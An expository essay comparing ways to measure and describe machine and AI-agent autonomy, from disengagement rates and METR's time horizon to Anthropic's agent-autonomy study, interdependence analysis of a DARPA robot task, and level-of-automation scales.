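| Joystick | Starts at 90 and collapses | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Waypoints | Starts at 75 and declines slowly | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fully autonomous | Stays at 40 | None | Unlimited |

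Lowering the minimum acceptable effectiveness moves the autonomous robot from last place to first. The result also depends on how effectiveness is measured, which Crandall and Goodrich described as subjective. A neglect time therefore needs to be reported with the standard of work and the conditions it assumes.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI workflows. If a step can safely run unattended for a time T, a person must review it at least 1/T times per unit of time. A step that is safe for 30 minutes needs two reviews an hour, and one that is safe for five hours needs 0.2 reviews an hour. If each review takes 2 minutes for the first step and 10 minutes for the second, the reviewer spends 2 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 minutes per hour on them. The safe time grows when the workflow is more predictable, but also when the company accepts lower quality, so a company could report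 more autonomy just by lowering its standards.

### ALFUS and the difficulty of the job

A drone that crosses an empty field and one that weaves through a city may both fly without an operator, but the second has a much harder job. NIST tried to account for this in a scheme called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS. Its general form is:

autonomy = f(independence from the operator, complexity of the task, complexity of the environment)

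Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, explain that ALFUS uses "level of autonomy" only for independence from the operator, and "autonomy" for all three factors together. So the two drones could have the same level of autonomy but differ in their autonomy overall.

They classify the combined measure as a ratio scale, but they also complain that ALFUS doesn't characterise tasks or environments and that its metrics lack a quantitative interpretation. The complaint counts against the classification, because nobody can claim that a city is twice as complex as a field without a way to measure complexity, and putting levels of operator independence into a formula doesn't make the steps between them equal. Reporting the three factors separately is safer.

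*A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (Pittman, 2024) describes a formula, proposed by Meakin in 2021, that gives operator independence a proper unit. It takes the number of changes in the state of the environment, subtracts the number of interactions with a supervisor, and divides by the number of changes. With 240 changes and 12 interactions, the score is 228/240, or 0.95. Like the intervention rate, the score depends on what counts as a change.

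Meakin's result can then be converted into an ALFUS level, and Pittman converts his own score into levels from 1 to 5. Any score from 2.0 to 2.9 becomes level 2 and 3.0 becomes level 3, so a machine at 2.9 shares a level with one at 2.0 but not with one at 3.0. This gives people a familiar label but discards the detail that was the reason for calculating a score. Pittman complains that earlier formulas work only in testing, because they require knowledge of a machine's goals that an outside observer usually lacks.

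### Disengagement rates and Goodhart's law

California's motor vehicle department uses a disengagement rate for self-driving cars. A disengagement occurs when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. The rate is the number of disengagements divided by the distance driven, and companies often invert it to give miles per disengagement. Both versions are on a ratio scale.

Gyagenda and Roth call the rate a bad measure because a company can lower it by choosing easy routes, good weather or a convenient time of day. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people treat it as a target.

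The choice of roads alone can have a large effect. Suppose a car disengages once every 2,000 miles on motorways and once every 200 miles in cities, and doesn't improve at all between two years:

| Year | Motorway miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 + 50 = 55 | 364 |
| Second | 18,000 | 2,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 1,053 |

The company could truthfully announce that its cars now travel almost three times as far between disengagements. Publishing separate rates for motorways and cities would expose the trick. But the company could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would improve the figure on every kind of road and make the tests more dangerous.

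Even when it is reported honestly, the rate of driver takeovers doesn't reflect how well or how comfortably the car drives, as Gyagenda and Roth point out. For example, a car might brake hard at every shadow and still never need a driver to take over.

### Control bits and contact time

Another approach treats a machine as autonomous if it needs little communication with its operator. Gyagenda and Roth report this formula:

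α = C × (B_C / B_T)^−i × (T_C / T_T)^−j

Here α is autonomy, B_C is the number of bits in the messages that control the machine, and B_T is the total size of the messages. T_C is the time spent in contact and T_T is the length of the mission. C, i and j are constants. The exponents are negative, so autonomy rises as control and contact decrease.

Suppose control takes up 20 per cent of the bits and contact takes up 10 per cent of the mission. With C, i and j all set to 1, autonomy is 1/0.2 × 1/0.1 = 5 × 10 = 50. If i is 2 instead, it becomes 25 × 10 = 250. The larger number is no problem by itself, since a change of unit can have the same effect. The trouble appears when the formula compares machines. In the table below, robot A is the one just described, B needs half as many control bits, and C needs half as much contact time:

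| Robot | Control bits | Contact time | i = 1, j = 1 | i = 2, j = 1 | i = 1, j = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| B | 10% | 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 20% | 5% | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

With both exponents at 1, B is twice as autonomous as A. With i at 2, it is four times as autonomous. The exponents can also change the order. B and C tie in the first case, B leads in the second, and C leads in the third. The constant C multiplies every score equally, so it cancels out of any comparison.

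The two inputs are good ratio-scale measurements, but "twice as autonomous" means something only after someone has justified the exponents, which express how much a saving in control bits is worth compared with a saving in contact time. A space agency that pays heavily for every minute on a large antenna could reasonably give contact time more weight. Its answer would then be right for its own missions, but it would not be a fact about the robots themselves.

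The formula also gives equal weight to all control bits, though a short command to abandon the mission may matter more than an hour of steering corrections. Gyagenda and Roth raise the same objection to an older measure of autonomy based on communication. Another problem is that autonomy grows without limit as contact time approaches zero, so a robot with a broken radio would score higher than any robot with a working one.

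### An ordinal level with a ratio-scale degree

Some formulas look quantitative only because their inputs are numerals. One that Gyagenda and Roth review divides problem-solving into defining the problem, exploring options, selecting one, implementing it and verifying the result, then averages the levels of automation assigned to each step. They list the result as a ratio-scale measure, but it isn't one, because an average of levels changes with the spacing between them. A second version replaces each level with the machine's actual performance divided by a standard. This is sounder if someone has measured the performance in real units.

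Their own framework keeps the two kinds of number apart. It has an ordinal level for what a machine can do alone, and a ratio-scale degree for how far it exceeds the requirements. Both start from two ratios for each capability, such as staying in lane:

- reliability = permitted variance of the error ÷ actual variance of the error
- responsiveness = permitted response time ÷ actual response time

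A capability passes if both ratios are at least 1. A car that meets every requirement everywhere it operates is at level 4, the highest. At levels 1 to 3, it meets them only in some places because its reliability, its responsiveness or both fall short elsewhere. Any machine that a person supervises or controls is at level 0.

For n capabilities, the degree is n² divided by the sum of 1/(reliability × responsiveness). This is n times the harmonic mean, a kind of average that one poor value pulls down sharply. A machine with two capabilities whose products are 1 and 4 has a degree of 4/(1 + 0.25) = 3.2. If both products were 2.5, the ordinary average would be the same but the degree would be 5. A machine that does everything fairly well therefore scores higher than one with the same ordinary average but uneven capabilities.

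Gyagenda and Roth applied the framework to two imaginary vehicles with seven capabilities each:

| Vehicle | Level | Degree on motorways | Degree in built-up areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 27.5 | Doesn't meet the requirements |
| B | 4 | 23.5 | 19.2 |

Vehicle B has the higher level because it can drive both in towns and on motorways. Vehicle A isn't precise enough for towns, where a car may stray only 0.29 metres from its intended position along the road, compared with 1.4 metres on a motorway. But A has the higher degree on motorways. B holds its position far more precisely there, to within 0.15 metres, but it only just meets the limit for sideways speed, which lowers its harmonic mean. Neither number could replace the other, since a buyer who drives only on motorways might choose A, but one who lives in a town could not.

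The degree still depends on choices about how to define it. It uses variance, the square of the typical error, so halving the error quadruples reliability, while a formula using the error itself would only double it. The degree also depends on who sets the requirements, since a regulator who permits larger errors raises every car's score.

The framework covers only machines working alone, which is a more serious limit for dividing work between people and machines. A robot arm whose operator approves every movement and one whose operator merely watches are both at level 0. The framework therefore does not distinguish between most of the arrangements that Sheridan's scale separates.

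### Anthropic's two kinds of number

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a large study of how people use agents built on its Claude models. It is especially useful here because it combines ratings with measured quantities.

The ratings came from 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls made by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy. A low score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it appeared to be operating independently. Claude rated risk in the same way. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

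Mean autonomy was 7.6 for automatic meeting reminders, 7.7 for cryptocurrency trading and 3.2 for retrieving patients' records. We can reasonably conclude that the agents retrieving records worked more closely to instructions. But the ratings are ordinal, so the gap of 0.1 between reminders and trading has no clear meaning. Anthropic described the scores as "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements" and deliberately set no rigid criteria for each number. Medians, or the share of calls rated 7 or above, would have fitted that description better than means.

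The measured quantities came mostly from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions:

| Quantity | Earlier, or new users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes |
| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff only | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Sessions in which every action is approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
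| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds), nearly doubled in length. The median turn barely changed from about 45 seconds, so the trend concerned a tiny fraction of the work.

The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping when Anthropic released a new model. The researchers inferred that the models' ability alone was not driving the growth, and that users were probably learning to trust the agent and trying more ambitious tasks. They acknowledged that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model takes shorter turns to do the same job, even if its users leave it alone just as much.

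Interventions per session fell by 39 per cent between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The success rate matters because fewer interventions alone could have meant that people had stopped checking. Sessions vary in how much work they involve, so a rate per hour or per task would be easier to compare.

The last two rows of the table show that experienced users let the agent do more without approval but also interrupted it more. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner approves each action and has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. A single autonomy score would have hidden this change or even cancelled it out.

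The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35 per cent of cases, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic concluded that autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release can't fully determine it.

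The study has several limits. It covers one company's models, and agents that make many tool calls are overrepresented in the ratings. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying conversations, and they couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later. Claude classified 73 per cent of calls as having a person involved in some way, but manual checks found that some of these had none, so the true share is probably lower. Better data would make that figure more accurate. Ratings from 1 to 10 can contain similar errors, but better data would not make the steps between them equal.

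### METR's time horizon

The best-known quantity in discussions of AI agents is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. It expresses a system's ability in human working time. A system with a 50 per cent time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs the AI system on the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict success from human time. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, the curve is:

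log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

The left side is zero when p is 50 per cent, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. With a at 4.2 and b at 0.7, this is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. Requiring 80 per cent success lowers the horizon for the same system to about 16 minutes, so a horizon is incomplete without its success rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Nobody could calculate a doubling time from levels of automation. If the trend continued, going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year would take between five and six doublings, or about 20 months.

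The trend is more certain than the individual horizons, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent.

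The time horizon measures task length in human time, which is a ratio scale, but equal ratios of time need not be equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the successes and failures of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task was for them. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their difficulty scale has no natural zero or unit, so it is an interval scale like Celsius.

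METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete by how long they take a human expert. The systems work on these tasks alone, so the horizon doesn't measure how people and machines divide work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that the horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended". Anthropic made the same point about its own results. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The figures don't conflict, because the first describes task difficulty and the second describes elapsed time. A company could still require a person to approve every command from a model with a week-long horizon.

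### Good units and the wrong quantity

The main objection to all these measures is that they can be precise and still measure something other than autonomy. For example, miles per disengagement may reflect a company's choice of roads, and minutes per turn may reflect a model's speed. Precision can make the problem worse, because people who would question a vague label may accept a precise number.

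METR's horizon has drawn this objection too, even as a measure of ability. The original tasks had answers that a program could check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR added work that requires judgement, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

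Supporters of measurement can reply that a level may also describe the wrong thing, such as a formal right of approval that nobody exercises, and that its vagueness makes the mistake harder to find. Critics can check a clearly defined quantity. Naam's own criticism depends on this. He could say how far apart the benchmarks and the workplace were because both figures were in hours of human work. If one source had put the systems at level 4 and another at level 3, nobody could have said how large the disagreement was.

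The reply is a convincing defence of measurement, but it doesn't show that any of these quantities is autonomy itself. The control-bits formula failed at this point, when it had to weigh one quantity against another without a reason for the weights. It is better to choose a measure for a particular decision and give it a plain name. A company deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know how long its agents can safely run between reviews. If it is deciding which jobs to give them, it needs their success rates on those jobs. An agent that does well on one of these measures may do badly on the other.

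## The case for describing tasks and dependencies instead

Levels, intervention rates and time horizons each rate a whole arrangement of people and machines on a single scale. Some engineers and researchers think this is a mistake that no better scale can fix. A designer needs to know which tasks the machine does, who can help when it gets stuck, and what information the person and the machine must get from each other. Two designs can have the same number and differ in all of these. Some of the most direct evidence for this view comes from people who tried to use levels at work and gave up.

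### Airlines and drilling engineers

In 2013 a working group that advised the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on how airline crews use automation. According to AIN's *Working Group Outlines Recommendations for Human-automation Interaction* (2014), the group had 34 members, identified 29 issues and made 18 recommendations.

It found that several airlines had defined levels of automation as a simple hierarchy and trained their pilots to use them. After some experience, the airlines concluded that this approach assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". They rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

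Pilots select the features separately, which makes them hard to rank on a single scale. The autopilot moves the flight controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, the flight director shows the pilot how to steer, and the flight management system calculates a path from the planned route. If each of the four were either on or off, there would be 16 combinations. A scale that starts with everything off and adds one feature at a time includes only five of them and leaves out the other 11. Of the 120 pairs of combinations, 55 have no natural order, because each combination has a feature on that the other has off. For example, an aircraft with only the autopilot on is neither more nor less automated than one with only the autothrottle on.

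Automated features also have modes, and the choice of mode can matter more than whether the feature is on. In 2004 the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet climbed with the autopilot in vertical speed mode, which holds a chosen rate of climb even if the aircraft slows down. The jet reached 41,000 feet at a dangerously low speed and later crashed. Other climb modes hold speed instead, but a level defined as "autopilot on" would not distinguish between these modes. Mode selection errors played a part in 27 per cent of the accidents that the working group reviewed.

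Some airlines required their pilots to use the highest level of automation possible. But observers on ordinary flights found that crews regularly had to return to basic modes, because air traffic controllers gave instructions that the flight management system couldn't easily follow. At one airline, the best crews stepped in after such an instruction and used a variety of modes to get back to an efficient path, while most crews left the system alone.

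This evidence comes largely from interviews and cockpit observation rather than experiments. The working group wrote only that "several" airlines had dropped their levels. Those airlines were using the levels as rules for pilots in flight, which is a harder test than using them to describe a system on paper.

Drilling engineers were considering levels as a design tool. Jamieson and Skraaning describe a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that a technical group on drilling automation had spent five or six meetings reviewing Sheridan's levels and a later set. He asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, was so surprised that he stood up to check that he had understood. Chapman replied that the levels were an abstraction not "fit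 for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

Silence at a workshop is weak evidence, and the person reporting it is a critic of levels of automation. Still, the technical group had studied the idea for some time before its members decided it didn't help them.

Jamieson and Skraaning also think that levels narrow the questions designers ask. A designer who starts with a ten-step scale will mostly ask whether to move up or down it. When they worked on highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many small automatic systems or with one that coordinated the rest, and whether one crew member should handle the exchanges with the automation or the whole crew should follow them. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels.

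### Human control and automation as separate axes

Instead of a single line from human control to computer automation, Shneiderman plots the two on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Surgical robot, camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A surgeon who operates through a robot still decides where to cut and guides the instruments throughout. The robot's precision lets her make finer incisions in hard-to-reach places, so the automation increases her control over the result.

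Shneiderman doesn't recommend the top right corner, where automation and human control are both high, for everything. An airbag or an implanted defibrillator has to act before anyone could intervene, and people learn the piano because they want to play it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor and wasn't mentioned in the manual, and pilots weren't trained to override it. A train that lets its driver take a curve at any speed gives the driver too much control.

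A defender of the single scale could reply that human control and automation rise together only because they apply to different decisions. A camera can set the exposure while the photographer chooses the subject, but the final exposure setting is either the camera's or the photographer's. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for single decisions, so the camera example doesn't refute their scale.

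That is a good defence of the original scale, but not of giving one level to a whole camera. Even for a single decision, a person can hand over most of the work and keep the final say. At level 5, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves.

Shneiderman's proposal accounts less well for the limits of human attention. An operator who has to approve 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each, so she may have very little control in practice, even if the design gives her complete control. His axes run from "low" to "high" without units, and two people could easily disagree about where to place her job on them.

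### An AI agent's autonomy and its reach

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also use two axes, but theirs have defined steps. For autonomy they adapt the five user roles from Feng and colleagues, from operator to observer. Their second axis is agency, by which they mean how far an agent's actions can reach:

| Agency | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on material that someone gives it | Summarise a document |
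| 2 | Use safe tools with no outside access | Check a draft form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Search a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make changes that are easy to undo | Add a draft note to a case file |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Submit a final filing or make a payment |

A payment is at level 5 of agency whether or not an official has to approve it, because approval belongs to the autonomy axis. Agency also differs from the technical ability that the ExxonMobil scheme rates, since a highly capable model with no tools cannot act on anything.

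Safin and Balta, researchers at an institute in Munich, think two kinds of agent suit public bodies and other regulated organisations. One has great reach but little autonomy, such as an agent that updates official records only when a person triggers each step. The other has great autonomy but can only read, such as an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts briefings for staff.

The axes are separate, but Safin and Balta argue that designers can't set them independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to catch its mistakes, so the less damage it should be able to do. A designer usually has to trade one against the other. To reduce how much the agent does alone, she could add a checkpoint, where the agent always stops for review at a fixed step, or an escalation, where it stops only if it judges that it can't safely continue. Checkpoints are easier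 to audit, while escalation takes less of people's time but depends on the agent recognising its own limits.

The steps on the agency axis don't neatly separate actions by their consequences. The legislation agent counts as read-only, but posting a briefing changes what staff see, and an official who trusts a wrong briefing may make a harmful decision. Level 5 also groups a small payment with a final court filing.

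Rating a system with two numbers instead of one can still fail to record a change in its design. Suppose the travel agent discussed earlier could now cancel bookings without asking. Its user might still count as an approver, and its agency would already be at level 5 because buying a ticket is costly to undo. The developers would have to describe what happens in each task to record the change.

### Interdependence analysis

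Interdependence analysis replaces the scale with a table showing how a person and a machine can help each other. Researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida developed it and used it to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Each team operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to walk to a hose, pick it up, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

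The method works as follows:

1. Divide the job into tasks and list the capacities that each one needs. To walk to the hose, for instance, someone has to recognise it, plan the footsteps and carry them out without falling.
2. Rate how well the robot and the operator could each perform every capacity: reliably, less than reliably, only in part, or not at all.
3. Rate how much the other one could help. The help may be impossible, or necessary because the performer lacks something. It may also be optional, making the work more reliable or quicker.
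4. Choose which kinds of help to support, and work out what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct.
5. Build features that meet these requirements, then check the whole table again, since a new feature can create or remove chances to help.

In step 4, something is observable if the other side can see the relevant facts, such as where the robot is. It is predictable if the other side can tell what will happen next in time to plan around it. It is directable if the other side can change it by a command, suggestion or warning. The aim is to provide only as much of each as the chosen kinds of help need, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

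For the hose task, the main ratings come to this:

| Capacity | Robot | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Can't | Does it easily from the video |
| Plan the footsteps | Can, given the position of the hose | Can supply the position and correct it |
| Carry out the footsteps | Can | Can hardly help, because of the delay |
| Position the hand | Sometimes fails | Sometimes fails, but each can help the other |
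| Check the grip | Can't | Can, with a suitable view |

The robot's software could plan footsteps to a target but couldn't find the target. The team therefore gave the operator a virtual hose to place in a three-dimensional model of the scene, and the software used the hose's position to plan the steps.

This arrangement required the operator to observe the real hose through the robot's sensors so that she could line up the virtual one with it. As the robot gradually lost track of its own position, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on her screen. She also needed a way to direct the plan, which she could do by dragging the virtual hose back into place. To catch a bad plan in time, she would also need to predict where the robot would step. The team used the virtual hose in all five runs and corrected the hose's position 34 times after first placing it.

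The operator could do almost nothing to help the robot carry out the footsteps, however, because balancing requires corrections much faster than the network allowed. The team concluded that the robot had to walk reliably by itself and put a lot of work into that. But it wrote no software for recognising the hose, because it expected the operator to remain better at this.

On Sheridan's scale, carrying out the footsteps might be level 10 and recognising the hose level 1. Both numbers would be reasonable, but they wouldn't explain why the robot does one task and the operator the other. A faster network would let the operator help with walking, while better vision software would let the robot help find the hose. The table shows a designer which improvement would change which row.

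The table also showed why the team's script for grasping and lifting the hose kept failing. The script replayed a recording of a successful attempt, but the robot sometimes put its hand in the wrong place and had no way to check its own grip. The engineers then had the script run one step at a time and showed the operator each step in advance. This still wasn't enough, because when she saw a mistake coming she could only abandon the script. In the final version she could also change, repeat or skip a step.

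During the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts. Half ran without any intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from all eight failures. She gave 99 per cent of her arm commands by moving a virtual arm on the screen, and the rest through a slower method the team had kept, which moved each joint separately. Without the slower method, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

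IHMC won the competition with 52 points out of 60, ahead of a runner-up with 39. Its robot and the runner-up's each fell 12 times, which fits the team's explanation that it won by recovering from failures rather than avoiding them. But the competition didn't compare design methods, and the engineers who credited the method with the win had also developed it. Their skill and their walking software may have mattered more.

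IHMC's researchers describe people and machines as members of a team. Other critics of a single scale of automation dislike that description. Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates or "co-active partners", and the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) advises against the word "teaming" because it can give people a wrong idea of what a system can do. The disagreement hardly affects the method, because an engineer who thinks of the robot as a tool still has to know that it can't check its own grip.

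### Ranking the operator's commands

A proposal published in the journal Systems in 2020 keeps a ranking but changes what it ranks. Its levels of human control abstraction classify a system by how detailed the operator's commands are. For a drone with fixed wings, they work like this:

| Level | What the operator decides | What the drone works out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, direct | The position of each control surface and the motor power | Nothing |
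| 2, augmented | How the drone pitches, rolls and turns | How to move the control surfaces |
| 3, parametric | Settings such as altitude and speed | How to reach and hold them |
| 4, goal-oriented | A goal, such as landing at a certain place | The path, including how to avoid obstacles |
| 5, mission-capable | The mission, before take-off | Everything during the flight |

Each step automates particular tasks, so a designer can look up which ones remain for the operator. The levels also roughly indicate how long she can look away. At level 1, a moment's distraction could make her miss a gust of wind. At level 3, she can turn to something else for a while, but she still has to watch for obstacles. At level 4, she can do another job until the drone alerts her.

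Systems with mixed controls need an extra rule, which classifies them by the operator's most detailed command. A car with cruise control is therefore at level 1, because the driver still steers. That ranking is a reasonable guide to how much attention driving requires, since she can't take her eyes off the road. But the same car without cruise control is also at level 1, so the ranking doesn't show that cruise control has taken over the speed.

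The system that stops an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground levels the aircraft at a safe height if the pilot doesn't respond to its warnings. The rules put this at level 3, where the operator remains responsible for avoiding other aircraft, even though the pilot may have passed out. The level correctly implies that the F-16 won't avoid other aircraft, but it assigns that task to someone who may be unable to do it. An interdependence table would have shown that, with the pilot unconscious, neither the pilot nor the machine could perform the task.

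### The machine's share of the tasks

Someone who has listed the tasks in a job can also count them. If a machine does 8 out of 10, its share is 80 per cent. Unlike a level, this share is a cardinal measure, so 80 per cent is twice as many tasks as 40 per cent.

The percentage of tasks automated can mislead because tasks differ in size. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take a person 40 hours in total, and a machine takes over eight that account for only 10 of those hours. The job is 80 per cent automated by number of tasks but 25 per cent by time. A manager who used the first figure to cut four-fifths of the staff would cut far too many.

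The share by count also depends on how someone divides the job into tasks. Splitting one of the person's two tasks into five lowers the machine's share from 8 of 10 tasks to 8 of 14, or 57 per cent, although nobody's work has changed. The share by time stays at 25 per cent.

Time has to mean the hours a person needed before the machine was introduced. If the machine finishes its eight tasks in one hour, the job now takes 31 hours, and the machine accounts for only 3 per cent of them. If time meant these current hours, speeding up the machine would make the job look less automated.

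Economists who study automation often treat a job, or a whole industry, as a set of tasks, and describe automation as machines taking over more of them. They can then weight each task by its cost to estimate what automation saves:

saving as a share of total cost = share of cost in the automated tasks × proportion saved on those tasks

If the machine's tasks make up 25 per cent of the cost and it does them for 40 per cent less, the total cost falls by 10 per cent. If we instead used the machine's share of the number of tasks, which is 80 per cent, the same formula would give 32 per cent.

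The share by time also limits how much faster the work can go. Even if the machine finished instantly, 30 hours of human work would remain, so a person could complete at most a third more jobs in the same time. She may also have to check the machine's work, a task that wasn't on the original list. If checking takes 4 hours, the machine saves her 6 hours out of 40, or 15 per cent.

Adding up tasks can also mislead when a result requires all of them. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from IHMC, uses the example of going to lunch, which consists of eating and paying. Someone who has eaten but can't pay has not successfully done half of it. Similarly, a machine that does eight of ten essential tasks hasn't produced 80 per cent of the result, because there is no result until someone does the other two.

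### The costs of more detail

Describing tasks and dependencies takes much more work than choosing a level. In a full interdependence table, each team member gets one rating as the performer of a capacity and another as support for each of the other members, so a team of n needs n² ratings per capacity. For a job with 10 capacities, a robot and one operator need 40 ratings, and a team of five needs 250.

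The ratings also go out of date as the design changes. For example, the operator could recognise the hose only after the engineers had built an interface that showed her the video. The analysis probably saved time in a competition with nine months of preparation, because it helped the team see what not to build. Analysing a simple product this way might take longer than designing it.

Dividing a job into tasks also takes judgement. *Interdependence design principles in practice* points out that designers can always split tasks further, until the list becomes unwieldy or absurd. Where they stop affects what they notice. A person grabs a cup in what feels like one step, but a robot may need help finding the cup and choosing how to approach it. If the designers list "grab the cup" as one task, they may never consider either kind of help.

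More detail also makes it harder to learn from one system about another. Jamieson and Skraaning worried that using several hierarchies at once, one for each stage or function, would leave researchers describing unique situations instead of making general predictions. The same concern applies even more to a table engineers drew up for one robot and one hose. Jamieson and Skraaning also warned against explaining everything by a single idea such as teamwork, so their criticism of levels does not mean they endorsed interdependence analysis. In its 2025 review *Function Allocation*, Idaho National Laboratory was still looking for methods that give designers more than descriptions of who does what.

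Finally, a table doesn't help someone who needs a quick answer. Some airlines tell pilots confused by the automation to switch it all off and fly by hand. The 2013 working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. But a frightened pilot has no time to look anything up and can remember the airlines' rule.

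The FAA framework tries to keep short labels while describing tasks. It starts from the principle that designers automate specific tasks and not the aircraft itself, and it puts each automated task in one of four categories:

| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot supervise? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
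| Alternative | Yes, in some conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all conditions | No | No |

These categories are effectively ordered levels, since each gives the automation a larger role than the one before. They are less likely to mislead than a level for a whole aircraft because each applies to a named task. An engineer can use them to work out how reliable a system must be and what its pilot must learn.

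Even taken together, however, the labels don't describe the pilot's whole job. According to the framework, the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to understand and manage them together. A pilot supervising eight tasks has to watch all eight at once, even if each would be easy to watch alone.

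## Whether levels predict how people perform

Moving a task up Sheridan's scale should give the operator less to do, but the operator may also know less about what the machine is doing and cope badly if it stops. If the levels rank a real difference between systems, these effects should grow as the level rises. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by having people do the same job at several levels of automation. They usually measure performance while the automation works, performance when it fails, perceived workload, and situation awareness.

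### Ten levels of a simple game

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber compared ten levels in one experiment, using their own list instead of Sheridan's. It divides four functions between the person and the computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997) gives the list in a table. The version below leaves out monitoring, which the person does alone at level 1, the computer does alone at level 10, and both share in between.

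| Level | Generating options | Selecting one | Implementing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2, action support | Person | Person | Both |
| 3, batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4, shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5, decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6, blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7, rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
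| 8, automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9, supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10, full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

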